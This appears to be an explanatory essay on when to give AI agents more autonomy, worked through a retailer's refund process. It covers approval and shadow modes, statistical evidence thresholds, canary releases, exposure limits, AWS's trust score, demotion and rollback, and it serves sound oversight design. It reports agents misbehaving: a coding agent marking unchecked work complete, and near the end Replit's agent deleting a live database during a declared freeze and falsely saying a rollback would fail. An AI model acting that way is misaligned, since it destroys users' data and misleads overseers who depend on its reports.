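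Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to verify. The retailer could hide the AI's proposal in a random 5% of cases until the employee has entered a decision. It would then also keep collecting shadow-mode data from a step already in approval mode.

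None of these studies tested rotating reviewers, but the fall in Anthropic's catch rate after 50 prompts is a reason to try shorter sessions. The choice of reviewer may also matter, since participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.

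A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, so the second reviewer stops another 24% of errors for another $2. For a $60 refund, this is worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than 13.9% of the time. For a $1,500 account closure, the threshold is 0.56%. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision, or the same anchoring can occur again.

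Separate reviews can miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

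## How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose the retailer's reviewers are attentive and have found nothing wrong with the system's last 50 refunds. A manager wants to let the system pay small refunds on its own, which saves money if it gets fewer than 4.2% of $60 refunds wrong. A run of 50 correct refunds doesn't establish that the error rate is that low, because a system with a 5% error rate would produce such a run about one time in 13.

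### What a clean record shows

As with the rare paths in an agent's log, the chance of n independent cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent has made no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on its error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule when there are more than 30 cases. The paper was written for surgeons who report no complications from a new operation.

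| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The retailer can rearrange the formula to find how many clean cases it needs before the upper limit falls below the limit set by the cost rule.

| Error | Acting alone is cheaper below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund for a kettle | 4.2% | 71 |
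| Wrong refund for a coffee machine | 1.8% | 167 |
| Wrong account closure | 0.17% | 1,796 |

An account closure needs about 25 times as many clean cases as a kettle refund because an error costs 25 times as much. The retailer pays the required 71 refunds in less than a day, but the required 1,796 closures would take 30 years.

These figures are correct only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60% of wrong refunds, the retailer needs 119 clean reviews instead of 71.

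The 95% confidence level is also a choice. At 99%, the kettle refund would need 109 clean cases, and at 50% only 17. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits of this kind can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision, and that it is better to be candid about everything already known.

Suppose shadow mode found two errors in 100 refunds, and approval mode then found none in 50. The best estimate of the error rate from all 150 refunds is 1.3%, and at that rate a $2 review prevents an average loss of 64 cents. At 5.8%, the upper limit based on the 50 approval-mode refunds alone, the same review appears to prevent an average loss of $2.79. A team using that upper limit would keep the reviewers, although they probably cost more than they save.

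The objection is sound in principle, but a manager who wants a promotion can overstate what is "already known". Caution is also cheap at this step, since reviewing another 21 refunds to reach 71 would cost $42.

### Allowing for some errors

A test that permits no errors rejects many good systems. A system that gets 1% of refunds wrong is far below the 4.2% limit, but it has only a 49% chance of processing 71 refunds without a mistake. A longer test can allow a few errors and still keep the upper limit below 4.2%.

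| Errors allowed | Refunds needed | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 49% |
| 1 | 112 | 69% |
| 2 | 149 | 81% |
| 3 | 184 | 89% |

The retailer should probably use the last row. Its reviews cost $226 more than the first row's, but a good system is much less likely to be rejected. For closures, allowing one error would raise the requirement from 1,796 cases to about 2,850, which is 47 years' worth.

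The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 71 cases, finds an error and then continues to 112, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

### Errors too rare to count

Developers of driverless cars face the same difficulty as the retailer does with account closures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) asked how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula above, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

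Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe 96 deaths, from (1.96 / 0.2)², to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, the retailer would need about 4,800 refunds to measure a 2% error rate to within 0.4 percentage points. A promotion doesn't require that precision, because the retailer only needs to know whether the rate is below the limit.

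Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has almost covered the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was struck by another vehicle. The taxi may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

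Waymo instead counts crashes that caused serious injury or death. It reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, although Waymo calculated the human comparison itself. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid most serious crashes and still do badly in the deadliest ones.

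The retailer could similarly count wrong fraud flags, which come before wrong closures and are more common. At 60 flags a month, it would have 1,796 flags in two and a half years. It would still have to show that a system that flags the right customers also closes the right accounts. Requiring approval for closures, at $10 a month, is still easier.

### Checking until the numbers look good

Suppose the manager checks 71 refunds every week and promotes the system after the first week without an error. If the true error rate is 4.2%, each week has about a 5% chance of being error-free. The chance of at least one such week is 40% over ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 93% over a year, so a manager who keeps checking will almost certainly promote a system that isn't good enough.

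Keeping all the earlier cases in the count helps, but repeated checks still make a wrong promotion more likely. Suppose the manager checks the results after 71, 112, 149 and 184 refunds and promotes the system if it meets the table's requirement at any of those points. A system with a 4.2% error rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing each check, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four. More checks would increase that 11% further.

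The retailer can avoid this without waiting for a fixed date. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every case. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then tracks which fits the results better. For the refund step, these could be 1% and 4%, with a 5% risk of a wrong decision either way.

A correct refund is about 1.03 times as likely from the good system as from the bad one (0.99 / 0.96), and an error is a quarter as likely (0.01 / 0.04). The tester keeps a running product, multiplying it by the matching factor after each case. The system passes if the product reaches 19 (0.95 / 0.05) and fails if it falls to 1/19.

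It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply:

- Each correct refund adds 0.031 to the score.
- Each error subtracts 1.386.
- The system passes at +2.944 and fails at −2.944.

With no errors, the system passes after 96 refunds (2.944 / 0.0308, rounded up). Each error adds about 45 to the number of correct refunds needed, which rises to 141 with one error and 186 with two. A third error within the first 42 cases ends the test, and the step stays in approval mode.

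By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 160 cases to judge a system with a 1% error rate and about 102 to judge one with a 4% error rate. A fixed-length test with the same two risks needs 261 cases and allows five errors. Systems with error rates in between take longer to judge. A system with an error rate of about 2.2% has an even chance of passing, although that rate is well below the cost limit. To promote such systems more reliably, the retailer has to choose a good rate closer to 4% and accept a longer test.

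The test protects the retailer only if the manager accepts a failed result. If the manager restarts the test the next morning with the same system, they are back to checking every week until the numbers look good.

A confidence sequence is a newer version of the same idea. It gives a range for the error rate after every case, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate. The manager can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. One simple confidence sequence needs 195 clean refunds to bring the top of the range below 4.2%, compared with 71 for a single check planned in advance. Versions designed for low error rates need fewer than 195. For a process with hundreds of cases a day, being able to check at any time is worth waiting for a few hundred cases.

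### Results by type of case

An average can meet the limit while one type of case doesn't. In an insurance industry study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did. But ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists results ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the cars may be no worse than human drivers there, but the overall result doesn't prove that they are better.

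A random sample of 299 refunds with no errors would include about 30 from the tenth of customers who write in a second language. The upper limit on the error rate would be 1% for all customers together but 9.5% for this group, more than twice the cost limit. To get 71 refunds from this group in a random sample, the retailer would have to check about 710. It would need to check only 142 if it picked 71 from this group and 71 from all other customers.

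Deliberately checking more of the rare or dangerous cases is called oversampling. It makes the combined error rate misleading unless the retailer weights the results. Of its 8,450 refunded customers a month, 400 receive a second payment, and these cases are where a duplicate is most likely. Suppose the retailer checks 300 of the ordinary cases and 200 of the ones with a second payment:

| Type of case | Cases a month | Checked | Errors found | Error rate |
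|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | 8,050 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Second payment | 400 | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The sample contains 23 errors in 500 cases, or 4.6%, which would fail the whole step. Weighted by how common each type of case is, the error rate is only about 1.4%. The retailer could let the system make single payments without approval and keep second payments in approval mode.

Splitting the cases into too many types causes the same problem as the weekly checks, because each type is another chance to pass by luck. If ten types all had error rates exactly at their limits, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The team should therefore choose a few types in advance, based on what could go wrong.

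### Cases that share a cause

All of these calculations assume that cases are independent. If 71 customers return the same kettle with the same fault, a system that handles the first claim correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. The retailer therefore learns little from those claims about how the system handles refunds in general.

Survey researchers make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten claims per product and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 71 clean refunds then count as about 25, and the retailer would need about 199 to match 71 independent ones. The retailer has to estimate the correlation from its own errors, so the corrected figure is only a guide. Spreading the sample over more products and weeks works better.

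Salako and Zhao (2022) study this problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, which covers safety-critical software such as the systems that protect nuclear power plants. They point out that failures often cluster. A self-driving car can enter conditions that cause a series of mistakes, or one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. A refund system might similarly work well for months until dishonest customers discover a type of claim that it wrongly approves.

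One method starts with the confidence an assessor can justify before testing, then assumes the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with it. Under some conditions, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because a long clean run could also come from software that fails rarely but many times in a row when it does. A few isolated failures make that explanation less likely.

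Salako and Zhao also find that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually reduce that confidence further. This is a reason for the retailer to finish replay and shadow mode before it counts cases towards a promotion. Their models are for software that must almost never fail, so a $60 refund doesn't need this much analysis. The models are more relevant to a fault that could double every payment for a week.

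### After the system changes

Even a well-designed test provides evidence only about the system tested. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A record of 1,000 correct refunds remains valid after the supplier replaces the model, but it may no longer apply to the system now making refunds. A new prompt, tool or memory can have the same effect. Shajari therefore doesn't assume that an agent keeps its authority after such a change.

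The evidence can also stop applying when the system hasn't changed. One of Shajari's examples is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. A severe disruption would undermine those tests, so the agent might have to trade within lower limits or only make recommendations. The Christmas returns could also undermine a spring test of the refund system. Shajari has tried the approach only in simulated trading.

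*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a stricter rule in Praxa, a program for controlling agents. Evidence about one named revision of the software doesn't count for another. This is safe and easy to audit. But if the rule were taken literally, correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would mean collecting all the evidence for the payment step again. At a step with few cases, the system would change faster than evidence could accumulate.

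The retailer can take a middle course if it can show that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao cite Littlewood and colleagues, who earlier used this kind of argument for a new system replacing an old one. A simple way to support it is to run both versions on the same stored cases and compare their decisions, because the new version can make an additional error only where the two disagree.

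Suppose the old version handled 149 refunds without an error, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 2%. If the new version then makes the same decisions as the old one in all 299 stored cases, the two probably differ in less than 1% of cases. Adding these two upper limits puts the new version's error rate below 3%, still under the 4.2% limit. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, because each upper limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The comparison needs no reviewers, so it is easy to run after every change.

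This comparison works less well for an inconsistent model. The production model in Wang's home-care study often contradicted its own earlier decisions, so even an identical copy would have failed. The comparison also doesn't help if the change gives the agent a tool that the stored cases never required. In either case, the retailer should return the step to approval mode and start counting again.

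### Promotion rules that depend on corrections

Several recent papers propose rules for deciding when an agent has earned more autonomy. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives some of the most explicit. Its agent learns from one professional and has a separate autonomy level for each skill. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews every one, and later produces work that takes effect after approval. At the highest level it acts independently under continuous monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions. The scheme has no level like limited autonomy, so moving from approval to independent action is a large step.

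The rule divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the share that a person corrected in each. After the first move into the sandbox, which needs only a person's authorisation, each promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a set threshold.
- If a validated quality scorer is available, enough outputs reach its minimum score.
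- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The first condition is meant to detect real improvement, but read literally, it would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start. That agent's correction rate would be zero in every window, so it could never fall. An agent whose rate fell from 10% to 3% could be promoted if the threshold allowed it.

A system with a steady, low error rate would pass this condition only by luck. If each window had 50 outputs, for example, and the correction rate stayed at 1%, the later window would have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 27% of the time. The condition would delay the promotion without showing that anything had improved. Requiring the rate to be no higher than before, instead of lower, would allow the perfect agent to pass. Dropping the condition once the rate is below the threshold would be even simpler.

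The threshold is more useful, but Weber and Taneja don't specify its value or the size of the window. With a window of 50 actions, the number in AWS's scheme, the upper limit would be 5.8% even with no corrections, which is too high for the retailer's refunds. Checking a new window each time also gives a mediocre system repeated chances to pass.

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks to detect inattentive reviewers, but their promotion formula doesn't use the results. The retailer should compare the threshold with the estimated error rate, not the raw correction rate.

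The rule for demotion is better. The system moves a skill down automatically if the correction rate exceeds a limit or if new requests look too unfamiliar. To regain its level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorisation. The system can therefore reverse a mistaken promotion without a manager admitting the mistake, provided that someone is still correcting the outputs.

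The published pilot doesn't test any of this. It compares ways of producing advice in one professional's style, with 40 to 60 prompts in each group and one AI model grading another's answers. After the researchers turned the professional's material into structured guidance, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and switching to another technique restored it to 0.957. Weber and Taneja state that the pilot reports no confidence intervals, significance tests or measure of agreement between graders. They present it as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often their rule would promote the wrong agent.

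### Evidence gates for coding agents

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, rely less on a reviewer's corrections. To verify an agent's claim that it has finished a task, they look in its activity log for an independent check that ran after the agent's last edit. The check could be a formal test or just a run of the changed program.

In 45 real sessions between one developer and a coding agent, the agent handed the work back without any check after its last edit in an estimated 23.4% of the exchanges that changed code (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items the agent marked as completed after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark.

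From these measurements, the two researchers, who work at Intel, propose five levels of autonomy with an evidence gate for each:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its work | A log of which edits succeeded, with the share of unchecked work reported to the user |
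| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Review unchecked or disputed claims | Every claim either checked or flagged, and no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that use each other's work | Audit samples | A record of every hand-off, and checks behind at least 95% of completion claims on a set of reference tasks |
| L4 | Merge and release code within a policy | Set the policy and review the audit | Signed records of where each change came from, and tasks confirmed against a known correct result |

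An agent passes a gate for one class of task at a time, which is close to setting autonomy by process step. It loses its level automatically if later results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The gates also define what kind of evidence to collect as autonomy grows, which a single correction rate doesn't.

The L3 target is for 95% of claims to be checked, far above the 42.2% that Khan and Kumar measured in the developer's sessions. They don't say how many claims an agent must make to show that it meets the target. By the zero-error formula, 59 checked claims in a row would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. If up to three claims could lack a check, the agent would need 153 claims in total.

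Meeting the target wouldn't mean that 95% of the work was right, because "verified" means only that a check ran. The prototype can't yet tell whether the check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. Khan and Kumar list this first among the improvements needed. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted a refund as correct because someone had opened the bank record, whatever the record showed.

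The definition of a check also had a large effect on the results. The first version of the software that looked for checks classed 42.1% of the exchanges as unchecked. After Khan audited samples and added kinds of check that the software had missed, the figure for the same exchanges fell to 25.1%. An agent could pass a gate after such a revision without having changed. The retailer should therefore write down what counts as an error before counting, and recalculate the old results if it changes the definition.

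Other proposals leave the numbers open or set requirements that nobody has met. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass rate at each higher level of autonomy, but leaves both figures to the engineer. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes gates for agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, including a replay of past emergencies and agreement with human analysts in shadow mode. No agent has formally passed even the first gate, partly because that gate requires measuring both whether the agent succeeds repeatedly and whether it declines to answer when it should, and no existing benchmark reports both.

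## Limited live operation and the way back

Suppose the refund system passes its test with three errors in 184 refunds. The retailer now has good evidence that fewer than 4.2% of its payments will be wrong, but during the test an employee reviewed every proposed refund before it was paid. Nobody has yet seen what the system does when the payment service times out, or how soon dishonest customers will learn which claims it accepts. Limited autonomy lets the retailer find out while little money is at risk.

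### Canary releases

Software companies have long introduced changes this way. In a canary release, they give a new version to a few users before everyone else. According to *Canary Release* (2014), the first users may be a random sample, the company's own employees or the people in one region. If the new version has a fault, the company returns those users to the old one.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. That overall rate could look like ordinary noise, so engineers compare the new version, called the canary, with a control group that still uses the old one. Google warns against comparing this week's results with last week's, because much else changes over time. The retailer should likewise compare the system with employees who handle similar claims in the same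 week. Otherwise it might blame the system for a rise in disputes caused by unwanted Christmas gifts.

A limited trial with a way back works well when errors show up quickly, as when a web service returns an error code within seconds. But payment software records a wrong refund as a success, and staff may not find the error until they check the bank records a week later. The trial therefore has to run for longer than it takes to discover an error. Going back also achieves less here, because returning claims to employees prevents further wrong payments but doesn't recover the money already paid.

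Limiting an agent to 5% of claims may not contain the harm. A faulty web page mostly affects the people who load it, but an agent can use a tool in a way that none of its earlier cases called for. If it has a tool for deleting customer records, it can delete all of them. The limit contains the damage only when each action affects a single case, so the retailer also has to restrict the agent's tools.

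### Five limits on exposure

| Limit | Example for the payment step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 5% of customers, chosen at random | A single action that affects many customers |
| Case type | Only orders with no earlier refund | Cases that the system assigns to the wrong type |
| Value | $100 per payment | Many small wrong payments |
| Daily volume | $1,000 a day in total | Errors that stay below the cap every day |
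| Working hours | Weekdays from 9 to 5 | Faults that nobody notices until later |

With these limits, the system could pay out at most $5,000 in the week before staff check the bank records, even if every payment were wrong. Without them, the fault that doubles every payment would cost $123,900 in a week. Having staff check the records every evening would reduce the retailer's maximum loss to $1,000, the same reduction as keeping the weekly check and cutting the daily cap to one-fifth of its size.

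The retailer should randomly select customers rather than individual claims. Google points out that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control group. Similarly, if the retailer selected individual claims, the system might pay a customer on Monday and an employee might handle that customer's second claim on Tuesday, which would mix up the results.

Software outside the agent has to enforce the limits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how to do this in Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Its example is meant to let only a user called John process refunds, and only up to $500. However, the rule only allows amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but it shows why someone should test each limit with payments just below it, exactly on it and just above it.

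A limit on each payment doesn't stop the system from paying $140 as two payments of $70, so the retailer also needs a rule that adds up earlier payments. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count or sum past actions within a time window, or that allow a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. These rules use the history of a session, so the retailer would have to check that a session covers the whole day and not just one claim. AWS uses a separate kind of rule for working hours. A company can also test a temporal rule in shadow mode first, using a log-only setting.

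### A schedule for the refund process

The retailer might stage its rollout like this. The dates and amounts are invented, and each change depends on the results of the one before.

| Weeks | What changes | Limit on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Every step runs in shadow mode | No proposal takes effect |
| 5–8 | Every step except account closures moves to approval mode | An employee approves each proposal |
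| 9–10 | Routine letters go out without approval | 5% of customers, then all |
| 11–16 | Reading, eligibility and amounts stop needing approval, one step every two weeks | An employee still approves every payment |
| 17–21 | The system makes some payments alone | All five limits in the table above |
| 22–25 | It makes more of them | 25% of customers and $3,000 a day |
| From 26 | It pays all first refunds of up to $100, at any hour | $15,000 a day |

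Account closures move to approval mode in week 13, after about 14 cases in shadow mode, and stay there. Investigations, fraud flags and letters about fraud also stay in approval mode.

The retailer automates payments last because the employee who approves them can still notice a misread order or an invalid return. From week 17, some refunds are paid without human review, so all four steps have to be right. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 3.9% of these refunds go wrong, just inside the 4.2% limit. At 1.2% per step, 4.7% go wrong. Every step could therefore pass its own test while the whole process fails, so the retailer should also test complete claims before week 17.

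The steps change one at a time because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Google strongly advises running only one canary at once for this reason.

Suppose about ten payments a day meet all five conditions in the first payment stage. The system then takes 19 working days to make 184 payments, and the fifth week leaves time for the last double payments to appear in the bank records. An employee can audit each day's ten payments the next morning for $20.

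Suppose the system makes 240 payments a day at full scale, averaging $50, for a total of $12,000. If a fault made it pay every claim twice, it would reach the $15,000 cap after 150 claims, having paid $7,500 in duplicates. Reaching the cap should alert someone, because it wouldn't happen on a normal day.

### AWS's trust score

This schedule relies on people to decide each change. In its scheme for graduated autonomy, AWS instead has software calculate a trust score from 0 to 100 and set an agent's permissions from it. The score covers the agent's last 50 actions and combines five measures:

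| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether tasks end with the expected result |
| Safety | 20% | Whether the agent respects its boundaries and uses only permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Whether its pattern of tool use stays the same |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasons before acting and follows the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoids needless retries and waste |

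The score places the agent in one of four tiers. Every new agent starts in the lowest, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score range | Permissions | Score needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible | None |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Can execute and modify, and people review anomalies | 76 |
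| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards | 96 |

An agent is promoted only after its score has stayed above the entry mark for a full window of 50 actions. It is demoted immediately if its total score falls to the bottom of the tier's range, its safety score drops below a separate minimum, or the software detects an attempt to inject instructions.

The five-point gap between the scores for entering and losing a tier prevents "flapping". Without it, an agent whose score hovered between 90 and 92 would lose and regain full access several times an hour.

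A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier with Cedar rules. It hides tools that the tier forbids and checks each call to the rest. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rules that permit it. The agent's own program also runs quick checks, for example for known attack phrases or passwords in a request, but AWS treats these only as a first filter.

AWS also plants test cases with known correct behaviour in the live traffic. These resemble the seeded checks described earlier but test the agent instead of the reviewer. Software checks whether the agent makes the expected tool calls in the expected order, and ignores how it words its answers. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tools has to pass a separate set of tests before it goes live. One unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release.

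The scheme also covers agents that delegate work to each other. If a letter-writing agent in T2 asks a payment agent in T4 to send a refund, the request gets T2 permissions, because the lowest tier in the chain applies. Otherwise, a restricted agent could get around its limits by handing the task to a more trusted one.

### What the score can hide

After 50 actions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is still 5.8%. AWS asks for a high score throughout a window, and each score covers 50 actions, so on the strictest reading a promotion is based on 99 actions. Even if all 99 were free of errors, the upper limit would be about 3%.

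AWS doesn't require a perfect score for full access, though. An agent that scores 84 on accuracy and 100 on everything else qualifies with a total of 96. If accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly, this agent got eight of its last 50 tasks wrong. At that 16% error rate, errors on $60 refunds cost an average of $9.60 per refund, while a review costs $2.

Keeping the tier is easier still. Each wrong task in 50 lowers accuracy by two points and the total by half a point. The agent can therefore make nine more errors before its total falls to 91 and it loses the tier. An agent that got 17 of its last 50 tasks wrong would score 91.5 and keep full access.

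The safety minimum probably wouldn't help. An agent that pays an invalid claim may use a permitted tool, respect every boundary and give a plausible reason. AWS does lower the safety score when operators reject proposals, and a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. But agents enter T4 from T3, where people review only flagged anomalies and so have far fewer proposals to reject. AWS doesn't publish a value for the safety minimum or any results from using the scheme.

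A window of 50 actions also covers very different lengths of time, depending on the action. The retailer's system makes 50 payments in about five hours, so a wrong payment would leave the window days before staff found it in the bank records. Fifty account closures would take ten months. If one agent handled both letters and closures, a wrong closure would drop out of its score after 50 letters.

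I think the larger problem is that the score applies to the whole agent. A T1 agent can only read, so it gets permission to write based on how well it reads. In shadow mode, the same agent would record the payments it would have made, which is much better evidence that it is ready to write. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) avoids this problem by setting a level for each skill. A sales agent may screen potential customers alone while its contract negotiations stay in shadow mode, and refunds above a threshold need approval regardless of the agent's record on other tasks. The design leaves open how results should raise a skill's level.

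The retailer could keep AWS's gateway, planted cases and delegation rule, but replace the total score with a separate error limit for each step, set by the cost rule. A good efficiency score then couldn't make up for wrong refunds.

### GitLab and the burden of proof

AWS keeps an agent at its current level of autonomy until it has earned more. GitLab, which sells software development tools, also wants a team to set a threshold, such as a success rate over a stated number of cases, before it widens an agent's autonomy. But once a step has met the threshold, the team has to explain at regular reviews why the step hasn't gained autonomy.

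This helps correct cautious organisations' habit of keeping checks they no longer need. If routine letters passed their test in March and an employee still approves all 10,000 in September, the retailer has wasted $120,000. The approvals would have continued without anyone deciding to spend that money, because no single manager gets blamed for keeping a check.

For account closures, the question always has a good answer, because approval costs $10 a month and the evidence would take decades to collect. But a manager who has to defend the same ceiling every quarter may eventually give in, even though nothing has changed, so the retailer should apply GitLab's rule only below each step's ceiling.

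GitLab suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, which is a risky measure when reviewers approve nearly everything. It acknowledges this risk and says a checkpoint that nobody really uses is worse than none. It also advises against treating a rise in the agent's requests for help as a failure, because the agent may be right to stop.

GitLab gives the example of a company whose first AI code reviewer was so noisy that engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and extended their use step by step. Later, an agent tried to fix each problem before a person did the final check. GitLab gives no error rates, so the example shows a sensible order of steps but not whether the thresholds were right.

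### Demotion and the emergency stop

For payments, the retailer could return the step to approval mode when any of these happens:

- The system pays the wrong person or calls a tool that the step doesn't need.
- Four of the last 100 audited payments are wrong.
- The model, its instructions or the returns policy changes in a way that the old evidence doesn't cover.
- Nobody has completed the audit for three days.

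A system with a 1% error rate has about a 2% chance of making four or more errors in 100 payments, while one with an 8% error rate has about a 96% chance. Over a dozen separate batches, the 1% system would still have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

That is acceptable because a false alarm costs only $480 a day, the price of reviewing all 240 payments, while the doubling fault costs $7,500 a day even with the cap. If attentive reviewers would stop the duplicates, demotion is worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 6%. Restoring a level too early risks the larger loss to save the smaller one, so it makes sense to demote at once and promote slowly. In *The Agentic Company OS*, software may lower a skill's level after a severe failure, but only a person may raise it, and the agent can't edit the record.

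An automatic trigger can also let outsiders interfere. If the retailer copied AWS's rule on injected instructions, a customer could put a known attack phrase in a message and send every refund back to the staff. A better rule would block that message, pass the claim to an employee and demote the step only if the agent acted on the instructions.

An emergency stop is for cases where even approval mode is too risky. In AWS's scheme, an operator activates one rule that denies every tool call, typically within seconds and without installing new software. This may interrupt the agent halfway through a claim, after it has paid the customer but before it has written the letter. The retailer therefore needs a list of unfinished cases and someone authorized to use the stop at any hour.

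### Undoing what the system did

Stopping the system doesn't repair its earlier mistakes. For changes to the retailer's own records, the simplest remedy is to save the earlier state before each action, as AWS's audit log does. Restoring that state takes some care, because putting back the whole old record would also erase any correct changes made after the agent's mistake, such as a customer's new address.

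Payments need a compensating action instead. *POLAR* traces this approach in agent systems to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A designer pairs each action in a long task with one that counteracts it. If a later step fails, the software runs these compensating actions in reverse order. For a wrong refund, the retailer would send the customer a correction, ask for the money back and then restore the amount on the case.

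An agent's own account of what it did is a poor basis for recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that planning a recovery with a language model is expensive and prone to invented details. Its software instead keeps a separate log of actions and works backwards through it.

Recovery can cause new errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, warns that a restarted agent may repeat an irreversible action, so a retailer could pay the same refund twice. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a scanner broke on Tuesday and wrongly marked parcels as arrived, the retailer could then list every refund that relied on those scans. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back.

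In *Cordon*, Chen and Dong (2026) avoid some of this by holding back irreversible effects. The agent's changes stay in a reversible area, and messages and payments go out only after software has checked the whole task. They report fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays. The retailer's payment and letter would go out only after the refund amount had passed its check. The method can't help if the check accepts a wrong refund.

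### When the level doesn't confine the agent

All of this assumes that an agent in approval mode really can't act without approval. Two deletions of live databases show how that assumption can fail.

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. Replit afterwards separated test databases from live ones and began work on a planning-only mode.

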